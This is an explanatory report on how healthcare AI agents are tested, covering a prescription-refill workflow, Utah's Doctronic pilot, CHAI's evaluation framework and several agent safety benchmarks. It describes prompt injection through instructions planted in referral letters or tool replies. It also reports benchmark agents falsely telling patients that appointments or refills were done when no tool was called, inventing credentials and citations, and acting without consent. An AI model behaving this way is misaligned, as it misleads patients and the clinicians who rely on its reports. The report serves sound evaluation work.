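# AI agents in healthcare: which risks have no established tests, and why

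## What healthcare AI agents do and what counts as a validated test

An AI agent in healthcare is software, built on a large language model, that plans and carries out several steps of a task with limited human input. Hospitals and companies use these agents to answer phone calls, draft notes, search patient records and renew prescriptions. Because agents take actions as well as answer questions, they can fail in ways that older medical software could not, and many of those failures have no established test yet.

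### Agents, prediction models and chatbots

A prediction model takes a fixed set of inputs, such as a patient's age, pulse and blood results, and returns one output, such as a risk of sepsis. A chatbot takes a question and returns text. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents differ from both because they work inside a clinical workflow, where they gather information, use tools and change their next step according to what they find. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025), Jonathan Chen, a professor of medicine at Stanford, also distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to act.

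The same language model can power both a chatbot and an agent, so the model's name isn't enough to tell which one a system is. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, sorted 557 studies by what each system did rather than what its makers called it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, count a system as an agent if it has at least one of four properties: steps whose results shape later steps, calls to outside tools or databases, memory that lasts from one step to the next, or several modules that divide the work. This definition is fairly broad and would include a system that looks up a guideline before it answers.

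The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US body that writes guidance on medical AI, makes a similar distinction in *Agentic AI*. Its framework excludes static prediction models, summaries that a model writes in one pass without tools, and basic chatbots that do not act on other systems. It also excludes a tool that only turns a recorded conversation into a draft note, but a software update that lets the tool fetch last month's results and queue an order would bring it within the framework.

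### Records, tool calls and trajectories

In a hospital, an agent does much of its work in the electronic health record (EHR), the system that holds patient data and orders. It often reads and writes records through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a common standard that gives each kind of entry a fixed form. A laboratory result or a prescription therefore has the same fields whichever company made the record system.

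A tool call is one request by an agent to another system. To find a blood result, the agent sends a call that specifies the patient and the test, and the electronic health record (EHR) returns a value, a unit and a date. To order a drug, it sends a call that adds an entry to the record. Calls that read the record can expose data, and calls that write to it can change a patient's treatment. Most of this data is protected health information (PHI), which is identifiable patient data covered by the US privacy law HIPAA.

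An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its steps and tool calls on one task, as distinct from its final answer. Older medical benchmarks use a fixed input, one response and a reference answer. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues argue that this format is inadequate for agents, partly because an agent can reach a correct diagnosis through needless or badly ordered tests, and partly because there are often several safe ways to care for a patient. They propose that panels of clinicians define an acceptable range of trajectories, and that testers check each trajectory for whether the agent acted sensibly, skipped a safety check or wasted resources.

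### One refill request, step by step

Suppose a patient messages her clinic through its website to ask for another 90 days of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, because she has nearly run out. Doctors set the dose using a blood test, which they repeat from time to time. The clinic lets its agent renew a prescription at the existing dose if the latest test is recent and normal. The agent must send everything else to a clinician. An agent's delegated authority is the set of actions it may take, together with the conditions under which it must stop or ask. Escalation is handing a case to a human because the agent should not decide it alone.

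| Step | What the agent does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the patient | Searches the EHR by name and date of birth | Opens the chart of someone with the same name, or retrieves the details of several people it had no need to look up |
| Read the medication list | Requests current prescriptions and doses | Takes an old dose as current, misses a drug that another hospital prescribed, or treats a sentence in a stored document as an instruction |
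| Read the laboratory results | Requests the latest thyroid test | Receives an empty reply because the connection failed, and carries on as if the result were normal |
| Decide | Compares the case with the clinic's rule | Renews when the rule calls for a clinician, or escalates so many easy cases that staff stop reading them closely |
| Write the order | Sends drug, dose, quantity and pharmacy | Enters the wrong dose, orders twice, or adjusts the dose, which it has no authority to do |
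| Or pass the case on | Puts a summary in a clinician's inbox | Leaves out the abnormal result, or picks an inbox that nobody watches; the clinician may also approve the request without checking |
| Message the patient | Tells her the outcome | Confirms an order that never reached the pharmacy, sends her details to someone else, or passes over a symptom she mentioned |

An error at one step in this table can carry through to later steps. If the agent opens the wrong chart at the start, it can carry out every later step correctly and still send another patient's dose to the pharmacy. The final message, which tells the patient that her refill is on its way, reads the same after most bad runs as after a good one. A tester who scores only that message will miss nearly everything in the right-hand column.

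Drift, a change in a system's behaviour over time, is a kind of failure that doesn't belong to any single row of the table. For example, an agent that handled empty replies correctly in February may fail to do so in March because the developer replaced the underlying model or the laboratory changed how it reports results.

A real service of this kind has run in Utah since January 2026. The state waived some of its licensing rules so that the telehealth company Doctronic could let its AI renew prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the system as an autonomous AI agent and says 192 drugs are eligible, including levothyroxine.

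The workflow in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) closely matches the table. An outside company verifies the patient's identity. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name on it to the verified identity. The system then queries Surescripts, a national prescription network, and must send the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Next, the patient completes an eight-part interview on topics such as side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. The agent then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or escalates the case. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

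The weak point is the laboratory step. Doctronic's interview covers whether the patient has completed the appropriate blood tests, but this is not the same as reading the results. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), found nothing in the public materials to show that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. If it cannot, the agent could follow all its rules and still renew the drug for the patient on levothyroxine despite an abnormal result in her hospital record.

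Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board objected on similar grounds and asked officials to halt the programme, citing side effects and drug interactions, as Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's proposal defends the programme on grounds of access. It points out that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and that clinicians already renew many prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The second point is fair, since it means the programme should be compared with a hurried human renewal rather than a full visit.

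### Where agents are at work

Refills are a small but growing part of current use. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October 2026 Utah's pilots also included the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

Agents also handle phone calls. A scheduling agent works out what the caller needs, matches it to a type of visit and books a slot under the clinic's rules. MUSC Health in South Carolina uses a voice agent called Emily, from SoundHound AI, that connects directly to the EHR. In July it extended Emily to its retail and specialty pharmacies, as Pennic reported in *MUSC Health Expands Epic-Integrated AI Agent "Emily" to Retail and Specialty Pharmacy* (2026).

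Much of the rest runs on software from Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record systems in the United States. Its three named AI tools are Emmie, which handles interactions with patients, including their messages; Art, which helps clinicians; and Penny, which handles billing and administration. Mount Sinai Medical Center was the first health system in Florida to give inpatient nurses the documentation tool Chart with Art, which drafts chart entries from bedside audio (Pennic, *Mount Sinai Medical Center Extends Epic's Ambient AI to Inpatient Nursing*, 2026). *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to go live with an Epic chart-review tool that pulls relevant facts from the record for an office visit. Prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before it will pay for a treatment, suits an agent because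 it consists largely of finding evidence in the chart and copying it into forms.

Some of these products only draft text for a person to approve, and the simplest of them are not agents by CHAI's definition. But the products are moving toward taking actions. In October, Epic launched Connectors, which lets Emmie, Art, Penny and agents that hospitals build perform tasks in other companies' applications, as Landi reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (2026). Each new connection adds an application that a mistaken tool call can affect.

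Fan and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed relied mainly on public benchmarks, simulations, old datasets and small panels of experts. They also found that researchers check safety and the reliability of the process less consistently than they check the accuracy of results.

### What makes a test validated

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Anyone can build one, and a high score does not necessarily mean that a system is safe. A validated test must measure the risk it is supposed to measure, give repeatable results, produce scores that predict what happens in care, and have a justified pass mark.

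Many medical instruments meet this standard, including the PHQ-9, a form on which patients rate nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27. Kurt Kroenke, Robert Spitzer and Janet Williams published the main validation study, of 6,000 patients, in 2001. To test whether the form measured depression, mental health professionals separately interviewed 580 of the patients. Of those with major depression, 88% scored 10 or more on the form, and 88% of those without it scored lower. To check repeatability, the interviewers asked patients the same nine questions by telephone within 48 hours, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84.

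In 2013, Gregory Simon and colleagues reported that PHQ-9 answers also predicted suicide attempts. Outpatients who marked thoughts of death or self-harm "nearly every day" had about a 4% risk of attempting suicide within a year, against 0.4% for those who marked "not at all". A cut-off below 10 catches more cases but wrongly flags more healthy people. When Brooke Levis and colleagues pooled 58 studies in 2019, they found that 10 gave the best balance between missed cases and false alarms. This evidence supports using the PHQ-9 only for depression, and wouldn't justify using it to test for another condition such as thyroid disease.

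Suppose the agent in the refill example renews levothyroxine even though the latest blood result calls for a clinician. A validated test of this failure would need cases where the record contains such a result and clinicians agree on what should happen next. It would score the order the agent wrote, not its message. Testers would have to run each case many times, because a language model can take different steps on the same input. They would also have to show that agents with poor scores harm more patients when clinics use them, which requires follow-up in real care and is by far the hardest part. Finally, someone would have to justify the pass mark, perhaps by measuring how often clinicians make the same mistake on the same cases.

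Ordinary monitoring, such as that in the Utah pilot, is far from a validated test. Under the pilot's agreement, physicians check the first 250 patients' prescription renewals before they go to the pharmacy, the next 1,000 afterwards, and then a monthly sample of 5 to 10%. The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase, including the share of requests the AI approves, its rate of agreement with physicians and, later, patient satisfaction. It does not set a minimum score for any of them.

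Doctronic has reported 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. Agreement is useful evidence, but a physician who reviews a renewal without the blood result can agree with an agent that also lacks it, and both can be wrong. About three months in, when a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but said that firm conclusions about performance would need more time. In later figures covering January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to Nonalgorithmic, and in 13 of the renewals under review both physicians disagreed with it and raised a safety concern. These results describe one service and do not provide a test that could be applied to another company's agent.

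### Four grades of test

Each risk falls into one of four grades, from no test to a validated instrument like the PHQ-9.

No test: nobody has published a way to measure the risk in agents, in healthcare or elsewhere.

The category "a test from another field only" covers risks for which a measure exists but was built for other work. For example, a benchmark of whether a customer-service agent follows an airline's refund rules has some bearing on whether a prescription-refill agent follows a clinic's rules, but it includes no patients, drugs or clinical reasons to stop and ask.

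A healthcare test is a research benchmark if researchers have built medical tasks and scored agents on them, but have not shown that the scores predict harm in care or that any particular score is good enough. Stanford's MedAgentBench, which scores agents in a simulated record system, is an example.

A validated test: all four conditions hold, for the risk in question and for the setting in which people will use the agent.

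A risk in any of the first three grades has a coverage gap, which means it has no validated test. The grades apply to risks rather than products, so the same refill agent can have a research benchmark for wrong orders and no test for another risk in the table.

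## Which tests exist and which are missing: the published inventories

Sorting risks into these grades requires a list of existing tests. CHAI (2026) released one for healthcare agents in July and marked where it found no test. Researchers outside medicine have compiled similar surveys of agent testing in general. The lists conflict in places, and these conflicts show how a gap in a list can arise.

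### How CHAI compiled its framework

A CHAI work group wrote the framework in the first half of 2026. Seven of the eight leads in CHAI's *Use Case Work Groups* came from companies that sell health software or medical information (Prompt Opinion, Practice Fusion, EBSCO/Dyna AI, Elsevier, PointClickCare, Innovaccer and Xsolis), and the eighth came from Duke University. CHAI also thanked 22 contributors, including clinicians and researchers at hospitals and universities. The group kept returning to how to evaluate agents "when no accepted gold standard for agent evaluation exists".

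It collected metrics (defined measurements such as an error rate) in two ways. CHAI's *Methodology for T&E Framework Development* describes the first, a literature search. Reviewers searched medical databases (PubMed and Embase), technical databases (IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library) and Google Scholar, and read white papers and regulators' discussion papers. Their searches combined terms for agents, healthcare work, and risk or evaluation, and they included only publications in English. Few studies test healthcare agents in real use, so the reviewers also accepted preprints, simulations, and work from other fields that seemed applicable.

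CHAI calls this a structured narrative review, in which reviewers follow a stated plan but select and weigh studies by judgement, rather than accounting for every study they find as in a systematic review. CHAI doesn't report how many papers it screened, so an outsider can't repeat the search and check that it gives the same result. It acknowledges that it couldn't access most of the safety tests that companies run themselves.

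For the second route, CHAI asked work group members to fill in a PowerPoint template with metrics that their organisations used or that they had found in publications and industry guidance. Staff then merged the submissions and removed the names. Removing the names probably made members more willing to share, but readers of the finished list can't tell which metrics a hospital relies on every day and which ones a member found in a paper.

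The group worked from five initial use cases, which CHAI lists as general healthcare, clinical decision support, phone scheduling, contract search, and pre-visit summaries. None is devoted to prescribing. This choice of use cases explains why the framework has several metrics for phone calls but none specific to refills.

### The grid of actions and risks

CHAI arranged its metrics in a grid of six action types by six risk domains. The first three action types describe how an agent acts, and the other three are kinds of healthcare work. Where CHAI thought a combination needed a metric but found none, it named the missing measurement and labelled it "coverage missing".

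| Action type | What it covers | Metrics | Named gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | Requests to other software in a fixed format | 17 | 6 |
| Computer use | Navigating screens, clicking and typing | 11 | 5 |
| Code generation and execution | Writing and running new programs | 5 | 5 |
| Data interaction | Finding and interpreting healthcare data | 0 | 6 |
| Context and hand-off | Preparing information for people or other agents | 0 | 6 |
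| Task execution | Carrying out real workflows | 6 | 4 |

Another 15 metrics apply to all six action types, for a total of 54 metrics and 32 named gaps. Two columns have no metrics of their own. They cover reading a chart and passing difficult cases to a clinician with a summary, which make up much of what the refill agent does.

The rows are even more lopsided than the columns.

| Risk domain | Metrics | Named gaps | Example of a listed metric | Example of a named gap |
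|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 3 | 7 | How often an agent's replies break a rule on what it may disclose | Whether the agent opens only the patient data its task needs |
| Liability and irreversibility | 30 | 2 | Whether the agent writes its tool calls correctly | How often the agent loses part of its input without any warning |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 6 | How far performance falls when inputs are noisy | How often an instruction hidden in a tool's reply takes over the agent |
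| Malicious use | 1 | 6 | Share of the agent's output that a second system checks | How often the agent writes harmful code on request |
| Third parties and supply chain | 4 | 5 | Whether the agent picks the right tool from a list | Whether the agent verifies where outside data came from |
| Agent-to-agent | 0 | 6 | None | Whether information survives a hand-off between agents |

The liability row has only two gaps, but CHAI used it for almost anything to do with whether a task succeeds, including patient satisfaction, response time and how often callers hang up. CHAI also assigned 11 of the 15 general metrics to liability, and none to privacy or prompt injection. The small number of gaps therefore doesn't mean that healthcare has nearly solved the problem of irreversible actions.

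Some of the metrics in rows with few entries have little to do with the risk they are listed under. Of the three under data privacy, one measures the uptime of a phone system and another checks whether a scheduling agent correctly hears a caller's name, date of birth and insurance details. Prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. The only metric listed for it measures performance when inputs or tool replies contain ordinary noise, such as errors and clutter. An agent could handle a badly scanned referral letter well and still obey an instruction that an attacker had planted in it.

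CHAI has also published a larger version of the grid with ten risk domains. The four additions are:

- life and patient safety, which covers how close an agent is to care, how severe the harm could be, how vulnerable the patients are and whether someone can override the agent;
- technology and data, which covers security, data quality and the ability to trace what the AI did;
- autonomy and delegated authority, which covers the agent's permitted actions, the triggers for escalation and drift in its behaviour;
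- financial harm and market integrity, which covers payment errors, unauthorised transactions and discriminatory financial outcomes.

The larger version also shows whether each risk needs attention before agents run, while they run, or both. Patient safety and delegated authority need attention at both stages. The additions correct an odd omission, since the healthcare framework previously had no row for harm to patients. CHAI also moved some metrics between domains, so the figure of 32 gaps applies only to the six-domain version.

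### The evidence behind the listed metrics

CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* gives each metric a definition, an intended use, supporting literature and a "benchmark", which here means a reference value. It has 63 entries, including one duplicate. For 52 of them, CHAI reports that the cited work supports no threshold or that no benchmark exists. Another nine give a study's results without a threshold. One of these reports that doctors changed 31.5% of the text in hospital summaries drafted by a language model, compared with 44.8% in those drafted by other doctors, but CHAI doesn't say what percentage would be too high.

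That leaves two entries with a numerical limit, and neither concerns whether an agent harms patients through a mistaken action. The first limits cost to $0.228 per completed task, a figure from a single study of efficient agents. The second limits a fairness score to 0.05. This score measures how much an agent's decisions would change if a patient's protected characteristic, such as race, were different. The limit comes from a paper about a software library, whose own method scored 0.042, while two ordinary methods scored 0.407 and 0.446. No safety metric in the framework has a justified pass mark, which is one of the four conditions for a validated test.

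CHAI describes its values as reference points, tells organisations to set thresholds against their own baselines, and explicitly rejects many specific numbers. According to its notes, the cited studies do not support 99.9% uptime, 80% user satisfaction, or a rule that a phone agent should end or hand over a call after 15 to 20 turns. These numbers probably came from earlier drafts or members' submissions, since CHAI says it rewrote one entry to remove an unsupported threshold. A hospital that sees such figures in a vendor's brochure should ask where they came from.

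Other entries cite studies that don't measure the metric at all. The metric for call abandonment, the share of callers who hang up before the agent finishes, cites a 2005 paper on how patients used online health services between 1999 and 2002. CHAI notes that the paper contains no abandonment rate and that someone needs to find a different study. The metric for patients' experience of a call cites a review of how to get more people to answer surveys. CHAI could not verify the sources for two other metrics, planning efficiency and success on tasks that a model has not seen in training.

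Many of the stronger citations come from other fields:

| What the metric measures | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Whether tool calls run successfully | 760 financial tools and 295 queries that need them |
| Decisions on incomplete information | 537 questions about companies' financial filings |
| Progress through intermediate steps | 300 legal research tasks |
| Whether a code change breaks something else | 2,294 software problems from GitHub |
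| Detection of missing protective equipment | Video of construction sites |

Using financial benchmarks to assess clinical agents can be reasonable, but they are more useful for ruling an agent out than for clearing it for use. A tool call has much the same structure in a bank as in a hospital, so an agent that often picks the wrong financial tool will probably pick the wrong clinical one too. A good score is less informative, because company filings contain nothing like a potassium result that is dangerous for one patient and normal for another, and the financial tasks were not designed to test whether an agent stops when it should.

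Medical evidence doesn't always concern agents either. The entry on processing time per record cites a model that takes 0.18 milliseconds per record to predict whether a patient will get worse after stroke treatment. CHAI places static prediction models like this one outside the framework's scope.

MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench, a newer set of 100 longer tasks in health records, come closest to an agent's work in a hospital. CHAI cites both for task completion. PhysicianBench belongs in the same grade as MedAgentBench because CHAI reports no score on either that would justify using an agent on real charts.

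Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, has since argued in an interview that the industry's biggest obstacle is the lack of evidence that healthcare AI tools work, which he ranked ahead of policy (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). The framework's citations support that view.

### What researchers measure when they test agents

One of CHAI's metrics is whether an evaluation covers enough kinds of measurement. CHAI gives no threshold for this metric. It gives percentages from Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*. They screened 138 papers from January 2023 to April 2025 on agents in medicine and other fields, and kept 84. For each paper, they recorded whether it used at least one measure of technical performance, safety, human factors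 or economic effect.

Technical measures such as accuracy and speed appeared in 83% of the papers, and safety measures in 53%. Human factors, such as trust and ease of use, appeared in 30%, as did economic effects. Only 15% of the papers combined technical and human measures, and 5% followed an agent over time. The last figure matters most for drift, which a single round of testing cannot detect.

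The 53% for safety is based on a lenient criterion. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues asked three yes-or-no questions about safety and counted a paper if any answer was yes. One question was whether the paper included a governance, compliance or alignment framework, so a paper could count even if it tested no unsafe actions.

The review's percentages are also inconsistent. It reports technical measures in 83% of papers overall, but in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry ones. For human factors, the overall figure is 30%, but the figures for the two groups are 34% and 57%. An overall average can't be lower than both groups' figures, so the exact percentages are unreliable, though the general pattern is believable. Fan and colleagues found a similar emphasis on accuracy in their much larger set of medical studies.

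### General safety benchmarks and whether they agree

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) looked only at safety benchmarks. They searched four research databases between January and March 2026 and traced citations from well-known papers. They included the 40 benchmarks that tested agents that can act, explicitly measured safety, security or alignment (whether an agent pursues the goals its developers intended), and gave enough detail for others to repeat the test.

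Li and colleagues built a coverage matrix of 40 benchmarks against ten risks. A benchmark had "primary" coverage of a risk if testing it was an explicit aim, and "secondary" coverage if some of its cases only touched on it. The first author made the initial assignments alone, and three language models then flagged doubtful cells for people to check again. They warn that the models' check doesn't replace a second, independent human reader.

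| Risk | Benchmarks with primary coverage |
|---|---|
| Interaction between several agents | 9 |
| Memory and stored state | 7 |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 5 |
| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 |
| Pursuit of the wrong goal | 4 |
| Effects on the surroundings | 3 |
| Robustness and reliability | 0 |

These counts overstate the depth of coverage. All nine multi-agent benchmarks give the agents a fixed set of tools in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Six of the nine measure only safety, so an agent that refused every request would score perfectly. Of all 40 benchmarks, 34 use a sandbox and only one uses live systems. Li and colleagues also found that nobody had checked the results against records of real incidents, so none of the 40 has been shown to meet the condition that scores predict what happens in use.

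If several benchmarks all measured one general quality, safety, they would rank models in roughly the same order. Li and colleagues tested this with twelve models current in early 2026 and four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection. ODCV-Bench, which Li and Fung helped to create, measures how often agents break ethical, legal or safety rules when under pressure to meet a performance target. The table gives results for four of the models as percentages, with higher scores being less safe.

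| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92 | 42 | 16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe of all the models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. To measure agreement across the whole set, the researchers used Kendall's W. For each model, one adds up its ranks on the different benchmarks. If the benchmarks agree, some models will have very low totals and others very high ones; if they don't, the totals will bunch together. Leaving aside a correction for ties, the formula is

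W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where m is the number of benchmarks, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. Identical rankings give a W of 1. Random rankings give about 1/m on average, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks. The result was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, so random rankings would agree at least this well about 94% of the time.

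Two limits in the data weaken this finding. Llama 4 Maverick did not complete AgentHarm, so W covers only eleven of the twelve models. Ten of those eleven scored zero on InjecAgent, and one attack in 50 succeeded against the other. InjecAgent therefore hardly ranks the models, and W in effect compares only the other three benchmarks.

Disagreement between tests of different risks also does not mean that any of them is faulty, just as a thermometer and a blood-pressure cuff can both work and still rank the same patients differently. But the result does mean that a good score on one safety test should not be used as evidence about other risks. A vendor whose agent refuses harmful requests has shown very little about how the agent handles an instruction planted in a referral letter.

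The contrast between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is more worrying, because they are supposed to test the same risk. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed essentially every AgentDojo case and resisted every InjecAgent one. Li and colleagues regard the AgentDojo failures as genuine, partly because models ranked much the same in four of its five simulated workplaces. But a systematic scoring error would also look consistent across workplaces, and such a high failure rate for three leading models is surprising enough that someone else should rerun the test. Whichever explanation is right, a hospital that used only AgentDojo would have reached the opposite conclusion from one that used only InjecAgent.

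### How to read an empty cell

An inventory may have an empty cell because no test exists, or because of how its authors searched, what they included, or how they classified what they found.

Some of the gaps in CHAI's six-domain grid appear because the grid omits eight metrics that are in the framework's full list. Three of the eight concern groups of agents: one tracks whether the group reaches agreed milestones, another adds up the risk across agents over time, and the third checks whether a protected attribute brings a systematic advantage in the outcomes. Yet the grid's agent-to-agent row has no metrics. The full list also has a metric for errors of omission, while the grid marks a measure of omitted data as missing. If these metrics were added to the grid, the agent-to-agent row would no longer be empty, but there would still be no validated test because none of the metrics comes with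 a threshold.

How CHAI searched matters more for prompt injection. CHAI marks a gap in all six cells of that row, while Li and colleagues found five benchmarks devoted to the subject. AgentDojo alone has 629 security test cases, set in email, banking, travel and office work. CHAI's reviewers paired their terms for agents with terms for healthcare, and a search like that can easily miss a benchmark about banking. Much of this row should be graded "a test from another field only", but CHAI uses the single label "coverage missing" both for that and for having no test at all. Some gaps in the privacy and agent-to-agent rows may deserve a higher grade still, because a few general benchmarks, such as AgentLeak and TAMAS, include healthcare scenarios.

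CHAI's list also points to a test that is missing from Li and colleagues' 40 benchmarks. Its noise metric cites AgentNoiseBench, a 2026 benchmark of how well agents cope with noisy conditions, while Li and colleagues call robustness a complete blind spot, with no primary benchmark. They may have missed AgentNoiseBench, or left it out because it measures performance and not safety. A clinician would find it hard to separate the two, since an agent that misreads a cluttered medication list has both a performance problem and a safety problem.

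An empty cell is more convincing when two groups with different search methods both report it, as has happened with lost instructions. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at a time, and when a long task fills that space, the software around it shortens or summarises the earlier material. This can remove an instruction such as "confirm before acting" without any attacker. In the refill example, the lost instruction could be the clinic's rule about abnormal blood results. Li and colleagues found no benchmark that tests for this loss of safety instructions. CHAI, in a separate and later search, identified a closely related gap that it calls the silent context truncation rate. This loss of instructions is among the best candidates for the grade of "no test".

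## Harm to patients from wrong, missing or misdirected actions

An agent's mistake usually has to get past several people and systems before it injures anyone. Suppose the refill agent sends the pharmacy an order for twice the patient's usual dose of levothyroxine. The record system may raise a dose alert, the pharmacist may question the order, or the patient may notice that her tablets have changed. If the error goes unnoticed, she takes too much thyroid hormone for weeks or months, which can disturb her heart rhythm and eventually weaken her bones.

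Other mistakes go through fewer checks. An order for the wrong patient can look normal to a pharmacist because the dose would be right for another patient. When the agent leaves out an action, there is no order for anyone to question. If it also wrongly tells a patient that it has sent her refill order, she has no reason to follow up until her tablets run out. Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others. A clinic can rebook an appointment, but it can't take back a tablet the patient has swallowed.

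The main evidence on these mistakes comes from three benchmarks. MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench test agents that work for clinicians in a simulated health record, and PatientAgentBench tests agents that talk to patients.

### Orders in a simulated record

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual EHR with 300 tasks and 100 patient profiles. Two internal-medicine physicians wrote the tasks, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes them. In one kind of task, the agent must look up a patient's potassium level, apply a dosing rule and write the matching order. It has eight rounds of tool calls to finish.

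The best of the first 12 models completed 69.67% of the tasks. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, February 2026) still cited that score as a sign of how far models were from real clinical work, but it is now out of date. By June, Wizwand, a website that collects published results, listed a top score of 88.8% on a test portion of the benchmark and 76.9% on version 2, whose developers added 300 multi-step tasks.

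These are short tasks, and most of the original ones need only a single lookup or order. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 much longer tasks, adapted from real electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question and the specialist reads the chart and replies in writing. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks. The agent works in a test record system that holds a de-identified and slightly altered Stanford record. It needs about 27 tool calls to retrieve the relevant results, decide what to do, place orders and write a note.

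Each task has about seven checkpoints, 670 in total. Software checks the orders directly in the record. An LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output) grades most of the reasoning and the written note. The agent passes a task only if it passes every checkpoint.

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best score on PhysicianBench, passing 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 31.7%. When GPT-5.5 was run three times, it passed only 28% of the tasks every time. *InclusionMed* (November 2026) compares 22 models on five equally weighted benchmarks, including PhysicianBench. Gemini 4 Argon had the best average, 49.1 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48.9. On PhysicianBench, the ten leading models still did worse at planning and carrying out treatment than at assessment and diagnosis, much as Liu and colleagues had found with older models.

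About half of the failed checkpoints in the May results concerned clinical reasoning. The researchers looked more closely at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found few plainly wrong conclusions. More often, the agent was broadly right but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

Another 19% of failed checkpoints concerned actions. Usually, the agent wrote the correct order in its note but never placed it. If the order was for a drug, a clinician who reads the note a week later will probably assume that the patient is taking it.

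An agent can also place an order but leave it unsigned. According to HealthRex's *SimEHR*, tests that connect an agent directly to the record's data miss this error. SimEHR simulates the screen of a health record system, which the agent must operate with a mouse and keyboard, as a doctor does. It is still a preview, and its developers plan a version of PhysicianBench that runs on it.

### Conversations with simulated patients

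*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon, tested agents that deal with patients directly. A language model simulated the patients, each with a generated medical record, a reason for getting in touch and one of six personalities, such as anxious or sceptical. The agent had 15 tools for managing appointments, prescriptions, virtual visits and personal details. It could see the patient's record but had to ask what the patient wanted. Ten models each handled the same 1,200 scenarios.

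Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, and an average of 3 or more counted as a pass. The judges had access to the tool calls, so they could distinguish appointments the agent had booked from ones it only claimed to have booked. The table shows pass rates, as percentages, for five of the models. Triage here means working out how urgently the patient needs care and what kind of care they need.

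| Model | Task completion | Clinical safety | Workflow accuracy | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 94 | 95 | 36 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 80 | 73 | 46 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93 | 56 | 58 | 32 |

These models complete tasks at similar rates, but their clinical safety ranges from 56% to 99%. In the most common safety failure, agents recognised that a patient was having suicidal thoughts but did not give her the 988 crisis line number. This omission was also the main reason for the few outright safety failures among the strongest models.

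Weaker agents also made things up, including clinicians' credentials, pharmacy details and citations to clinical trials. The Qwen3-Next agent often told patients that it had booked an appointment or submitted a refill when it had called no tool. GPT-OSS-120B also scored poorly on safety, but it rarely made such false claims and usually offered a workaround, so general ability alone doesn't explain them.

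The strongest agents had a milder version of the problem. Some Claude-based agents told patients that their appointment was on July 2 when the tool had booked it for July 3. Other agents acted before the patient had agreed, which led one simulated patient to ask, "Wait, did you actually send that?"

Even weak agents generally escalated clear emergencies. The hardest cases were requests that looked routine, as most refill requests do, but came from patients with complicated histories. For example, an agent might change the pharmacy for a patient whose record showed several medicines, worsening symptoms and suicidal thoughts, without ever asking how she was.

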